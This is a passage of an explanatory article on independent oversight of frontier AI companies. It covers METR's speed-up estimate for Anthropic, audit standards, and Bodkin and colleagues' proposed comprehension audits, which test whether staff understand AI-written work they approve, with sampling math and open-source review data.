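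METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, estimated how much AI had sped up the company's progress, which is hard to measure. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted parts of it. METR's central estimate was that AI had doubled the pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Work that used to take a year would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four months at the high end.

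The estimate is more credible coming from METR than from Anthropic, which wants to look fast to investors and safe to regulators. But it is too imprecise for some decisions. If Anthropic had promised to pause once its progress doubled in speed, the board couldn't have used METR's result to determine whether that had happened. An estimate of speed also doesn't show whether any particular change was sound.

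Readers have to trust any reasoning that depended on the redacted parts. Even with the redactions, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its successors on its own, and prompted calls for regulation, according to NPR. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would have allowed a finding it disliked, because rapid progress may please investors even though it alarms regulators, and the company sold its shares to the public two weeks later. Allowing a finding that its safety staff had approved models they didn't understand would have been stronger evidence.

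### Published standards for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1, a voluntary checklist on which evaluators record how independent they were, what access they had and how openly they could report. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. AEF-1 makes weak terms visible, which should make it harder for a company to describe a restricted assessment as independent. It covers access to models, data and documents, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An assessor could therefore satisfy it and still be unable to ask an engineer why she approved a change.

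*Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Brundage and others propose outside audits, defines four assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff to find out how the company's processes work in practice. Transluce's six-week pilot was too short for AAL-2. Apollo's four months may be long enough, but Apollo was restricted in talking to employees, which fits poorly with a right to interview them.

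Neither standard obliges a company to do anything. A law signed in Illinois in July 2026 does, and it is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company can't withdraw from a legal requirement as it can from a pledge. But the audits don't start until 2028. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic holds, the company will by then have made as much progress since the law was signed as would have taken about three years at the earlier pace. A yearly audit also mostly examines changes that took effect long before. It can reveal that a company's approvers were careless, but it can't block a change before it takes effect.

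### Questioning the people who approved a change

None of these arrangements tests whether the company's own approvers understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to test this. The audits examine "contributions", meaning pieces of research or engineering that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or training recipe. A contribution may consist of hundreds of edits by hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result answers for all of it, however much of it an AI wrote.

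Bodkin and colleagues' concern has some experimental support. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they weren't significantly faster either. Learning an unfamiliar tool differs from supervising a research project, but both depend on whether people still come to understand how something works when an AI does the work.

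The audits have six stages:

1. **Onboarding.** Auditors with the expertise of the company's own specialists learn its systems, much as a new engineer would. The auditors rotate, so that new people periodically examine each team.
2. **Monitoring.** They follow code changes, experiments, computing budgets and coming approval decisions, and look for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. **Selection.** They choose contributions within an agreed budget, some at random and others because they are important or look risky.
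4. **The audit.** After preparing in private, they notify the team and question it at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes.
5. **Response.** The team can ask for corrections or appeal. Unless the contribution passes, it must also make good whatever its members didn't understand.
6. **Strategic updates.** The auditors look for patterns across many audits, improve their grading and report to the company's leaders and the public.

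The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No single person has to understand everything, as long as someone present can answer for each important part. The auditors expect deep knowledge of the design, the code and the research process, but only reasonable familiarity with the results.

The auditors give one of three grades. A **pass** means the team showed acceptable understanding of everything examined. A **conditional pass** means there was a gap in the team's understanding of a less critical part, or a gap that opened when somebody left the company. The team must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors return to check. A **failure** means nobody could explain something important. The company must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors have verified the remedy. Repeated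 failures can also force a unit to withdraw what it has already released.

The conditional pass resembles JPMorgan's approval of the risk formula. The bank's reviewers approved it on condition that the office automate its spreadsheets, but the office never did. A named owner, a deadline and a second visit make the condition harder to forget. A conditional pass still needs a fixed penalty for missing the deadline, or it will become the easy way to avoid a failing grade.

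An auditor who contributed to the work or supervised it in any meaningful way must withdraw from the audit. This recusal rule keeps auditors from judging their own work, but it doesn't cover other conflicts of interest, so it would let an auditor examine a team that she hopes will hire her.

The team or its managers can appeal to an audit review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or the company's own oversight staff. The board may order a new audit by different people, but should rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, since the team could study before a new one. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal, which is sensible because a team could otherwise appeal just to go ahead with a release. The board's membership matters a great deal, because if it consists of company staff, managers who dislike a failure are appealing to their own colleagues.

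### How many audits are enough

The auditors can question only a small share of contributions, so the number they examine determines what they can learn. Suppose a fraction f of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen one then has a chance of 1 − f of passing, and if the results are independent, the chance that n audits all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability P of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

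1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ P, which means (1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − P.

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f).

If 10% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 90% chance of finding a failure, n is at least ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 2.303 / 0.1054 = 21.9, so they need 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the number for several cases:

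| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The figures assume that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors recognise only half of the real failures, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and they need 45 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding one. The method is too slow to be practical for rare problems. If 1% of contributions would fail, a 90% chance of finding one takes 230 audits, or over two years at two audits a week. A 99% chance takes more than four years.

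The calculation also concerns whether the company has a problem, not whether any particular change is safe. If a company makes 1,000 important contributions in three months and audits 22 at random, Ana's training data has about a 2% chance of being audited. If all 22 pass, the company can be about 90% confident that fewer than 10% of its contributions would fail, but that could still leave almost 100 that nobody fully understands. For a decision as serious as training a successor, the auditors should examine every case.

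### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source projects, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The data came from 224 organisations and covered between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. By the end, at least 17% of the changes showed traces of AI, and the true share is certainly higher because much AI use leaves no trace.

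| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes without detected AI that another person formally reviewed | About 80% | About 80% |
| The same for accounts that submit changes in bulk | About 50% | Under 30% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, changes without detected AI | 100 (baseline) | 46 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, changes with detected AI | No AI detected | 36 |

For ordinary changes, people still review about as often as before but write much less about each line. The gap in review rates between changes with and without AI, typically about eight percentage points, disappears when every contributor counts equally. Review looks worse for the 42 bulk accounts, which each had at least 300 accepted changes in some quarter and tend to rely on automation. Part of the decline in their review rate came from a change in which projects were active, since the typical rate was 40%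 in projects active throughout the study.

Reviewers may be doing as much work as before. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. If each line gets 36% to 46% as many comments, the total number of comments would be 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for different groups, but it suggests that a similar amount of human attention now covers almost three times as much code. A company would therefore need more reviewers, or fewer changes that require review, rather than more effort from each reviewer.

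Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, since reviewers may now ask an AI model their questions instead of a colleague. Bodkin and colleagues treat a drop in comments as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem. Open-source projects also have different incentives from the leading companies. The evidence supports auditing those companies more than it predicts what auditors would find.

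### Cramming, cost and dependence

A team that learns of an audit might study its own work for the first time. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the team about the audit only after the auditors have prepared, and by scheduling the meeting too soon for the team to study much. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold. The auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, and must not count rehearsed answers as evidence of understanding.

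That last judgement is difficult, because a capable engineer can learn a lot about her own project in two evenings with an AI tutor. She has to disclose what she learned afterwards, but auditors have few ways to catch her if she doesn't. A company could make cramming less useful by having each approver write a short explanation of an important change, and predict what it will do, before it takes effect. The auditors could then compare her answers with a dated record. She might have an AI write the record too, but she would still have to defend it aloud.

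Audits are supposed to make people study their work before approving it, so doing so for fear of an audit isn't cheating. Bodkin and colleagues want failures to have no effect on anyone's performance review, which makes honest answers easier but weakens the incentive to prepare. Failures would affect the team's release instead, and that may be enough incentive for a team leader who has promised a launch date.

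A pilot of 22 audits would take only about 150 hours of the company's employees' time, including 132 hours in meetings (four people for 90 minutes per audit). Two outside auditors would spend about 1,000 hours over three months, or about 45 hours per audit. At that rate, the 90 audits needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, if the failure rate is 5%, would take two people about a year. A company of Anthropic's size could easily afford this, but people who could question its researchers as equals are scarce, and most of them could work for an AI company instead.

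In the pilot, the two auditors would grade each topic separately before comparing notes, which protects their independence of judgement. Bodkin and colleagues want them to agree at least 90% of the time, which tests whether the grades are meaningful. But agreement would be easy to reach if nearly everyone passed, and two auditors can agree because they share a blind spot. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that a pilot with few failures couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the auditors had missed that they didn't. One remedy is to test the auditors on planted cases, as was done with the nurses who checked drugs containing errors. The company could alter the contributions that some teams present, without telling the auditors. The auditors' grades would then show whether they noticed that a team's explanation no longer matched the code.

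A more basic limit is that the audits measure understanding, not wisdom, so errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures. In one of the paper's two fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and still passes because its members know exactly what they left undone. An approver who fully understands a risk but accepts it because she wants the launch to go ahead would also pass. Comprehension audits address the third way an approval can be empty, when the approver can't understand the change, but they don't reduce an approver's interest in the outcome.

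The auditors have interests of their own. If the company pays them, they may hesitate to halt its most valuable release, and if it doesn't, they may still depend on it for access to the models they study. Bodkin and colleagues accept that few independent organisations have the necessary expertise, and that these rely on the voluntary cooperation of a handful of companies. They regard compulsory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose as the strong remedy. AI companies would then lose the choice of auditor and the ability to negotiate the fee, as Gujarat's factories did in the experiment.

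Even then, somebody has to enforce the result when a contribution fails. Under the proposal, the company's own engineering and research leaders carry out the pause while auditors check that they comply. The pilot wouldn't oblige the company to pause anything. An auditor who finds that a failed contribution has gone into a training run anyway can report it to the board or, where the law provides for one, to a regulator. If neither acts, the company has ignored an objection from people with the access and knowledge to make it, as JPMorgan did with its Quantitative Research team.
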